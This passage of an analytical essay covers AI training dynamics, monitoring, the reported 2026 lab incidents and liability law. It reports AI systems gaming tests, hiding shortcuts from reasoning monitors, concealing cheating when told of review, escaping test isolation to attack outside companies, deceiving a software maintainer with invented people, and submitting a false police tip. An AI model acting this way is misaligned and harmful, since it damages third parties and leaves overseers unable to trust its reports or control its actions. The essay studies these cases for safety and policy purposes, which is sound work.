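The strategy can also fail because of the insect's biology. *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca* describes an African stem borer whose resistance to Bt maize was dominant, so an insect with a single copy of the resistance gene could survive on the crop. Mating with refuge insects then no longer produced offspring that the maize would kill. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* found that refuges still helped against dominant resistance, because a large supply of susceptible insects dilutes the resistance gene.

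### Training as selection

AI models don't mate, but training does select among their behaviours, since it makes answers that a scoring program rates highly more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes the result:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

In this equation, s is how strongly an answer shows some trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The first term, the covariance of ω and s, is positive when answers with the trait become more likely. The second term covers changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, since a flattering answer stays flattering. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If a training step makes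 them 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.1 and the flattering share rises from 50% to 60%. The share can rise even if the scoring program doesn't check for flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for another reason.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the model earned points only for correct answers. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that was bad at arithmetic scored better by agreeing with the suggestions. The equation closely matched the change in the model's behavior.

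Selection needs variation to work on, in models as in bacteria. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that rewarding task success made a model's existing profitable violations more common, and that violations also appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none. Some of these may have already been in the original model, like a rare mutation already present in a population, rather than arising during training. Each violation rate in the experiment was based on 48 attempts, and a violation that occurs in 1% of runs has a 62% chance of not appearing in that many.

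Developers also penalise violations, but *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalties can't reliably remove them. In one of its examples, an agent negotiates a deal by email and must keep its user's messages private. One version of the agent never reveals the messages, and another reveals them only when a reviewer wouldn't notice. Both versions behave well and earn the same score whenever the reviewer would notice, so penalties never favour the first. When the reviewer wouldn't notice and the deal can't close unless the messages are revealed, the second earns more. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) adds that more training of this kind can make a model better at avoiding the monitor and therefore less safe.

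This argument shows that training records can't reveal which version a developer has, but not that the developer has the dishonest one. A model penalised for a thousand leaks may leak less everywhere, because a rule without exceptions is simpler than a rule with them. Baum and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity would favour honest behaviour, but they expect the reward for finishing tasks to favour dishonest behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that effect is.

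### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a useful case in which Google mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. Such a penalty trains what the model writes in its notes as well as whether it takes shortcuts, and developers read those notes to find out what the model is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). These figures come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

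During the run, open talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. A developer who watched only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. The openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in open talk.

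For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the scoring program could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but not that it caused the 26% rise, since a model may find more shortcuts as it trains regardless of what is penalised. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, warned against training hard on what a monitor reads.

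The penalty acted on shortcuts that the model mentioned, and unmentioned shortcuts became more common. In this respect, the penalty closely resembles an antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria it can't kill.

### Evidence that models can simply improve

Baum and colleagues discuss a more encouraging result, a 2025 experiment in which developers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs. However, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers found that such awareness reduces covert behaviour. Baum and colleagues therefore doubt how much of the improvement is real. But a rise of 2.2 percentage points can't account for a fall of 12.6 points, unless the model often recognised a test without writing that it had.

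Clearer instructions can also work very well. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which the specification contradicted a test. Five of them cheated to pass the test, in 88% of runs overall. After the experimenters added one sentence about whether the specification or the test had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 the agent reported the conflict. At least some of what looks like resistance in AI agents is a response to confusing instructions. Unlike resistance in bacteria, it can disappear when the instructions are clarified.

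Developers' choices also seem to matter a lot. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that tempted them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. This gap would be surprising if selection made hidden cheating inevitable, though a model that recognised the scenarios as tests would also score well.

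Baum and colleagues want developers to presume that a model got good results because it recognised the test, until someone rules this out. That is a sensible precaution before a dangerous deployment but a poor way to test their theory, because high and low rates of cheating would both count in its favour. Researchers need other evidence, such as records of real use and examinations of what happens inside the model.

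### Advantages over doctors, and one disadvantage

An AI developer has more control over a model than a doctor has over bacteria. The developer can examine the model's internal workings, test it in thousands of situations, and go back to last month's version if this month's is worse, whereas nobody can withdraw a strain of bacteria. A resistant bacterium also leaves more descendants without anyone's help, but an agent that escapes notice leaves none unless the developer trains the next model on its work. Most of the selection therefore happens where the developer can measure and change it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. The developer's advantages shrink once a model's files are published and other people begin to train it.

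The disadvantage is that a language model, unlike a bacterium, can prepare for a control it has never encountered. Its training data includes descriptions of audits and monitors, and it can reason about whether one is present. In an example OpenAI published, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved something similar. OpenAI's agents had been working on a set of hacking exercises, and an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets couldn't be broken into as intended. According to Baum and colleagues, most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks. Many expected the scoring program to check their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed interest in tampering with those transcripts. Unlike insects,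 which become resistant only to toxins they encounter, these agents were responding to a check that had apparently never existed.

Announcing a control may therefore change behaviour for better or worse. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that rewarded cheating. When the researchers told the model that a program would review its work, its rate of concealed cheating rose from 4% to 19%. The training makes this an extreme case, but it illustrates a problem that pest control doesn't have, since moths can't understand an announced spraying schedule.

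### Stewardship for AI controls

The best-known rule of antibiotic stewardship, the careful use of antibiotics, is to hold some drugs in reserve. The equivalent for AI is to keep some tests out of training. These tests are valuable because the model has not been trained on them, just as a reserve drug is valuable because bacteria have seldom been exposed to it. Unlike refuges, they do not dilute bad behaviour.

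Reserves wear out with use. Xinhua's *Antibiotic resistance rising among children worldwide, study warns* (2026) reports that resistance in children rose fastest for drugs that the World Health Organization (WHO) lists as last resorts or as needing close watch. A withheld test can wear out even if no model ever trains on it. Suppose a test catches 90% of models that have a hidden fault, and a developer whose model fails keeps making new versions until one passes. If every version still has the fault, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is

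1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A developer should therefore record how often it uses each test and, after a failure, find the cause before trying again. An outside body that held some of the tests could limit the number of attempts.

The Google result suggests protecting written reasoning in the same way. If developers leave it out of the reward, it remains a better guide to what a model is doing. Like a refuge, this has a drawback, because developers must tolerate unpleasant reasoning that they could easily train away. A company under pressure to release a presentable model may be tempted to train it away, and its customers would have difficulty seeing the harm to monitoring.

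Combining controls can also help. Some Bt crops produce two toxins, so an insect resistant to one dies from the other. If one insect in a million can survive each toxin and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one in a trillion can survive both. But a single mutation sometimes protects against two similar toxins. Similarly, two AI monitors built from the same model may miss the same things. A monitor and a spending limit are a better pair because they fail for different reasons.

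Developers also need to distinguish a warning sign from a control that has failed. If laboratory tests find less susceptible insects but the crop still works, *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* recommends that growers keep monitoring and confirm the finding before declaring resistance. An AI model mentioning that it is being tested is likewise a warning sign, but if it behaves well only when it mentions being tested, the control is much closer to having failed.

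Antibiotic stewardship alone has limits. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, estimate that using 10% fewer antibiotics would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, about 0.5% of deaths from bacterial disease. Clean water and vaccines prevent infections, so their benefits don't depend on whether a drug still works. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is to remove dangerous options altogether, which Baum and colleagues recommend for rules that no gain should outweigh. Training can't reward an agent for deleting a database it can't reach. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend this approach, known as least privilege, and the best argument for it may be that it depends so little on how the model adapts. The restrictions still have to withstand an agent that looks for further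 access, as the one at PocketOS did.

Plans achieve little without money and inspection. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against drug resistance, but only 42 have one that is funded, in use and monitored, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). American regulators require a resistance plan before a company can sell a Bt crop. Governments could similarly ask AI developers which tests they are holding back, how often they have used them, and what they will do when a control stops working.

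## Do misuse rules work when no person chose the harm?

Rules against misuse have a different weakness from controls on AI agents, which may stop working as the agents adapt. The people who enforce misuse rules look for someone who wants to do harm. In the summer of 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests, and as far as anyone has found, no person chose the victims.

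### How dual-use rules work

A fermenter can grow vaccines or anthrax. Governments call such technologies dual-use, and because a ban would also block the good uses, they mostly try to keep these technologies away from people who would misuse them. American and European export officials keep lists of sensitive goods, but they also screen who will receive an item (the end user) and what it is for (the end use). Even an unlisted pump can need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons programme.

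The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also makes legality depend on purpose. A state may keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities that it can justify for peaceful ends, such as testing a vaccine, so the same vial can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another.

People who oversee research ask what others could do with the results. By 2011, two teams had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended withholding details in case somebody used them to cause an outbreak, then supported publication after the teams revised their papers.

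Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, so someone who takes home the wrong umbrella by mistake has not committed theft.

Laboratories also follow biosafety rules, which work even if everyone in the building means well. Unlike a lock, which keeps thieves out, an air filter contains a virus whatever anyone intends. Biosafety is therefore a better precedent than export control for harm that nobody chose.

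### Malicious users in AI safety frameworks

AI developers built their early safety frameworks largely around malicious users. Anthropic (2024) gave the example of testing whether a model could help create biological or chemical weapons, and such tests were part of the policy that guided its safeguards. Researchers often measure this as "uplift", the extra chance of success that a model gives a person. A simple estimate of the added harm is

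R = N × (s₁ − s₀) × H,

where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, s₁ and s₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and H is the harm from one success. If 20 people a year attempt an attack and the model raises their chances from 1% to 3%, it adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. But if nobody attempts one, N is zero and so is R, however capable the model is.

An agent that attacks without being told to adds a separate amount of expected harm, M × p × H, where M is the number of times people run the agent, p is the chance of a successful attack in each run, and H is the harm from each successful attack. Screening customers does little to reduce this harm. A company with a million runs a day and a p of one in ten million would still expect a successful attack every ten days.

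Developers had noticed this gap. The same Anthropic post introduced tests of whether a model could sabotage its users' decisions or the systems that oversee it. A later risk report from Anthropic (2025) covered harm caused largely by a model's own actions and excluded cases where a person's malice was central. But the newer tests didn't predict what Anthropic's models would do in 2026.

### The incidents of July 2026

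The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking. The company had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got online and went to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, for the answers to their test.

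OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. Agents improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it might still lead to a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then took a different agent's post of "GO" as authorisation. Some agents refused to join in.

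OpenAI's staff chose to run the test with the filters off and without the monitoring they used on much of their other work. In late May, one team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company describes what followed as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nothing it has published suggests anyone there wanted Hugging Face attacked.

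Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

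Meta's disclosure in August was much shorter. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, an independent testing company, accidentally gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, called the cause "basically human error". Human error explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked a real target. In a letter released by her office (2026), Senator Blunt Rochester also questioned how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

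The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

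AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the mistake can't explain every case, since an agent also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

The frequency of such attacks evidently depends heavily on the setup. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs among the roughly 141,000 transcripts it searched, or about one in 23,500, although the search missed some transcripts.

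### A false tip to the police

The agents in those incidents had at least been told to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behaviour in more ordinary tasks. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact.

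Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police tip form to say it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them almost three months later, and then found it had been marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

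In Pennsylvania, pretending to give police information about an offence is a crime only if the person knows they have none. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it. The people who designed the task made a foreseeable mistake by letting a model fill in forms on random websites, but carelessness does not amount to making a false report.

### Whose state of mind

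American criminal codes often distinguish four states of mind. The published evidence about OpenAI's staff and the Hugging Face attack supports some of them much better than others:

| State of mind | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone wanted the agents to break in | None |
| Knowledge | Someone was practically certain they would | None |
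| Recklessness | Someone knew of a serious risk and ran the test anyway | Weak: one team had seen early signs, but the leaders handling the July problem did not grasp them |
| Negligence | A reasonable person would have recognised the risk | Stronger: OpenAI says some early signals should have triggered a faster response |

The main American hacking statute requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers, so even proof of recklessness would probably not be enough. Some American courts have combined what a company's different employees knew. That might help a prosecutor prove that the company knew of the risk, but it would not establish intent, because no employee intended the access.

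Finding a guilty mind in the model is no easier. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on Claude's account. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often attacked in simulated versions of AISI's test even when, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

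Anthropic calls this "recklessness", but unlike the legal term, the word here describes a tendency to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm. Engineers can measure that tendency without knowing what the model believed. A court would have much less evidence if it had to decide whether Mythos 5 really thought it was in a simulation.

### Why the filters were off

Some safeguards against misuse would have worked in these incidents. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. Such filters examine what the model is doing, so they can stop a misbehaving agent as well as a malicious customer.

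The developers' filters were off because the testers were trustworthy. AISI could disable them as a trusted testing partner, and OpenAI and Anthropic trusted their own staff. An export official screening AISI would also have found a reputable end user with a legitimate end use. Relying on trust in this way makes sense if the danger comes from bad people, but the testers' good intentions didn't restrain the agents.

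Testers do need to switch off filters to measure what a model can do, just as virologists sometimes need live virus, but virologists work with it in a sealed room. Monitoring can help as well, although one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Laws about what models do

California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, covers harm that a model does by itself as well as misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a powerful model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert help with a weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful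 human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The comparison with a human avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but a court must still consider intent for crimes such as theft. It has to imagine a human who moved the same money and decide what that person was thinking. The most sensible approach is to presume the intention that the conduct normally indicates, much as Ayres and Balkin propose. Cyberattacks are easier to handle because the law lists them separately and doesn't require the comparison.

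SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety plans, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, but it doesn't require developers to compensate victims. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. It might still count as a critical incident if the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and thereby showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They did get around the controls, but it is debatable whether they used deception to do so and whether that showed such a risk.

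The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that companies that sign it must assess. It defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without a malicious user. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The EU's AI Act separately imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models.

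The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

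*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company has a serious argument that it is exempt. But the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test meets that description once its agents are inside another company's servers, and OpenAI could answer that it never planned a real-world test. A broad exemption would have the odd result that the Act applies least during research and testing, when developers are most likely to have switched off their filters.

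In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as the news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This resembles the old rule for escaped tigers, since a victim would not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. Its drafters would need to settle whose intention matters, because a customer might order an attack that the developer didn't intend. They would also need to decide who pays when someone other than the developer runs a test. A rule that considered only the developer would make Anthropic pay for harm in an exercise where AISI had chosen to leave internet access on.

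### Whether negligence law is enough

Defenders of existing law reply that somebody always chose to build, test or deploy the agent. Ferguson treats AI systems as tools carrying out people's orders, and California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming a system's autonomy. On this view, victims don't need to prove that anyone chose the harm, because they can sue whoever failed to take reasonable care.

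The reply is strong for the July incidents. Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody can yet say who is liable, but that is truer of criminal law than of negligence. Unlike the operator of MJ Rathbun, the developers in the July incidents are identifiable and rich, and they have published long accounts of what went wrong. The trial consultant Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

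Following normal practice may not fully protect testers, though AISI says that its settings were common in tests of advanced models. American courts have not accepted custom as a complete defence since at least 1932, when a tugboat company had to pay for barges lost in a storm. The company was liable because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few other tugs had them. After July 2026, testers will also find it much harder to call such attacks unforeseeable.

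Negligence law still leaves some victims without a remedy. OpenAI's agents escaped partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. If agents escaped from a future laboratory that had taken every reasonable precaution, their victims would have no negligence claim. In the case of the false police tip, someone was probably careless, but nobody suffered a loss worth suing over.

Timing matters even more. Governments screen buyers of dangerous microbes because no lawsuit could make up for an epidemic. Damages may be adequate for a stolen dataset, but they are a poor substitute for prevention if an agent could cause harm on the scale that SB 53 describes. Regulators could borrow from biosafety and require a developer to show, before it switches off a model's filters, that the test environment is sealed and that someone can stop the test quickly. Two precautions already in use don't depend on finding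 a person with bad intentions. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests of its most capable models that use tools, and AISI requires its staff to justify internet access for each test.

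## Does calling AI an agent shift blame and policy views?

When no person chose a harm, people still look for someone to blame, and the wording of a report may affect whom they pick. "The agent deleted the database" and "PocketOS deleted its database with a coding tool" describe the same event, which took nine seconds. Margaryan fears that describing machines as agents gives power to the companies that control them, and Ferguson also objects to describing AI tools in human terms. If they are right, a company could avoid some blame just by calling its product an agent. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot before a tribunal and failed, but jurors and voters may be easier to influence.

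Experiments can test whether calling AI an agent shifts blame or policy views by changing only the wording. If an experiment instead changes what the AI does, for example by having it choose to commit a crime itself, people may blame it more because of that choice and not because of the word "agent".

### Changing the words

Wording can change how much people blame a person. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave each participant one of two accounts of a tablecloth catching fire. Those who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more than those who read that "the candle toppled", and thought she should pay more. Another team replicated the result in 2022.

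Petersen and Almor, in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested the same thing with a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. In both versions of their story, the chatbot recommends a dangerous cure for the common cold, several people end up in hospital, and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the tool version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The 122 participants, all American students, rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

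The average responsibility ratings hardly differed. The AI's rating was 49.9 under agent wording and 49.1 under tool wording, and the company's was 72.1 and 69.3. Effects appeared only in regressions that included participants' self-reported experience with AI, which for most was very little. In these regressions, agent wording raised the AI's rating among inexperienced participants but not among experienced ones. Petersen and Almor also report that agent wording lowered the company's rating at every level of experience.

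That last result is hard to accept, since the company's average was slightly higher under agent wording. The published coefficients are puzzling too. In both the AI and company regressions, the coefficient for wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive. For the AI, Petersen and Almor interpret this pattern as more responsibility under agent wording among inexperienced participants. Unless they coded the two regressions differently, the pattern should mean the same for the company, and only experienced participants would have blamed it less under agent wording.

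The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The company's averages differ by 2.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8, so agent wording could have lowered the true average by 5 points or raised it by 11. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when ratings have a standard deviation s:

n ≈ 16 s² ÷ d².

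With s = 23 and d = 5, this comes to about 340 people per group. Petersen and Almor had 57 and 65.

Their two stories differ in content as well as grammar. Only the agent version mentions an error, and only the tool version mentions "the company's data". Either detail could affect blame, regardless of the sentence's subject.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) had participants read about accidents in many settings, such as a car factory where a metal rod impaled a worker's shoulder. Some read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that it was a "fabrication machine". On a seven-point scale, participants blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines in one study and 0.35 points more in another. They also thought the robots were better able to plan and control themselves, which statistically explained much of the difference in blame.

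Participants in the first of these studies also judged the manager responsible for safety, and the label "autonomous" had no detectable effect on the manager's blame (a change of only 0.03 points). Participants may have inferred something about the machine's abilities from the word, so this was not purely a change of wording. Since even that label did not detectably change the manager's blame, people evidently do not treat blame as a fixed amount that shifts from a human to a machine. Dawtry and Callan did not ask about the manufacturer.

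### Giving the AI a personality

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo made the AI seem more human without changing the grammar. In one experiment, an AI decided the order in which a university's medical workers got COVID-19 vaccines and put high-status people first. Half the stories called the AI Tay and described it as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. The other half called it an AI-powered program. Participants separately rated the fault of the AI, its programmers, the company and the government from 1 to 7. Tay received more blame than the nameless program, but blame for the other three was not significantly lower in the Tay stories.

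In a later experiment, participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties. This time, the AI's share was higher and the company's was lower when the AI was humanlike. The evidence for the drop in the company's share is weak. Joo got a p-value of .045 from a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .09, which is above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The story also described the humanlike AI as able to make intentional decisions, so the AI's apparent abilities changed along with its personality.

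When shares must add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share reduces someone else's, so the format of the question produces part of the result. The result still matters in practice because juries often divide fault into percentages, as the Florida jury did in the Tesla case. But that jury could not assign a share to Autopilot, which cannot pay damages. Jurors who blame a machine usually have to assign its share to a person or a company, a constraint Joo's participants did not face.

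Joo's participants blamed the company more than they blamed the AI, even in the humanlike versions. None of these experiments shows a company escaping most of its blame because of how its product was described.

### Changing what the AI does

The AI's actions had much larger effects. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants, all based on a story in which a man uses a popular AI system and hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank get hacked. The studies varied who made which decisions. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the result, and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

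In the opening study, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and Brown's at 45. About a quarter of their explanations for these ratings mentioned intention or foresight, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

The next study compared this story with two others. In one, Brown orders the AI to break into the bank. In the other, he only tells the AI about his political ambitions and need for campaign funds, and it decides that money would increase its own influence. The table gives the average blame in these stories and in the two studies that followed.

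| Story | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI | Blame on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not asked |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | not asked |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | not asked |
| The AI orders the hacking, Brown does it | 87 | 57 | not asked |
| The AI asks for money, Brown chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | not asked |
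| Brown orders the hacking, after a careless release | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, after inadequate tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI could choose the means, participants gave it 27 points more blame and Brown 37 points less. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The shift therefore came almost entirely from the choice of means, which current agents already make. That is reasonable if blame depends on who picked the harmful act.

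The stories with reversed roles show that people don't treat a human and an AI alike. An AI that turned an innocent request into a bank robbery got 74 points, while a man who did the same got 94. Even for making the innocent request, Brown got 50 points, while the AI got 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse or choose something else.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) had 628 participants read about a human and a machine acting independently in settings such as driving, medicine and war. Participants assigned blame according to which of the two had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In one of the three studies, more blame for one party meant less for the other. The results may differ from Carro and Lagnado's because neither agent in these stories takes instructions from the other. A machine that acts alongside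 a person may seem more independent than one that answers a request.

### Bringing in the developer

Carro and Lagnado's stories about the developer come closest to the worry about companies. In the version where Brown orders the crime, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the crime, Brown had gone grocery shopping while it worked, and the developer had failed to test it properly.

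When the AI chose the crime, the developer got 82 points of blame, more than the AI or Brown. Brown's blame was 14 points lower than in the story without a developer, even though he had now left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame did not change significantly. So the AI's choices did not protect its developer from blame here, and the developer seems to have taken on some of Brown's.

Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a bad test result and for not testing enough, although they thought the harm was more foreseeable in the first case. A company would therefore avoid little blame by choosing not to look for dangers.

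But both stories state outright that the developer was careless, and Carro and Lagnado did not test a story with a careful developer. In real cases, the two sides usually dispute whether the developer was careless. People also can't blame a party they don't know about, so a news report that never mentions the developer could well protect it more than one that calls its product an agent.

The last of the five studies kept the events the same but described the AI in more detail, as a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the AI chose the crime, the tool got 79 points of blame, the model 70 and Brown 28. Brown had received 50 when the story presented the AI as a single system. Those two scores come from separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain some of the 22-point drop, but it is far larger than the effect Petersen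 and Almor found for grammar.

This result matters for agents built from several suppliers' parts. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, ran on OpenClaw and on models from several companies. Readers who saw an accurate description of all these parts might blame its operator less, even though the operator's conduct would be the same.

### Blaming a tool

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people hold an AI responsible even when they see it as a tool, which suggests that calling AI a tool does not keep blame on people. Their 746 participants read about a driver whose AI assistant warns of danger, either by speaking or by making the steering wheel vibrate. Participants agreed that the assistant was a tool. On a scale from −100 to 100, they still rated it 47 points more responsible for a crash if it had been on than if it had been off, and the driver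 28 points less responsible.

The assistant got even more credit when the driver avoided a crash, with a rise of 137 points. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a humanlike voice was not the cause.

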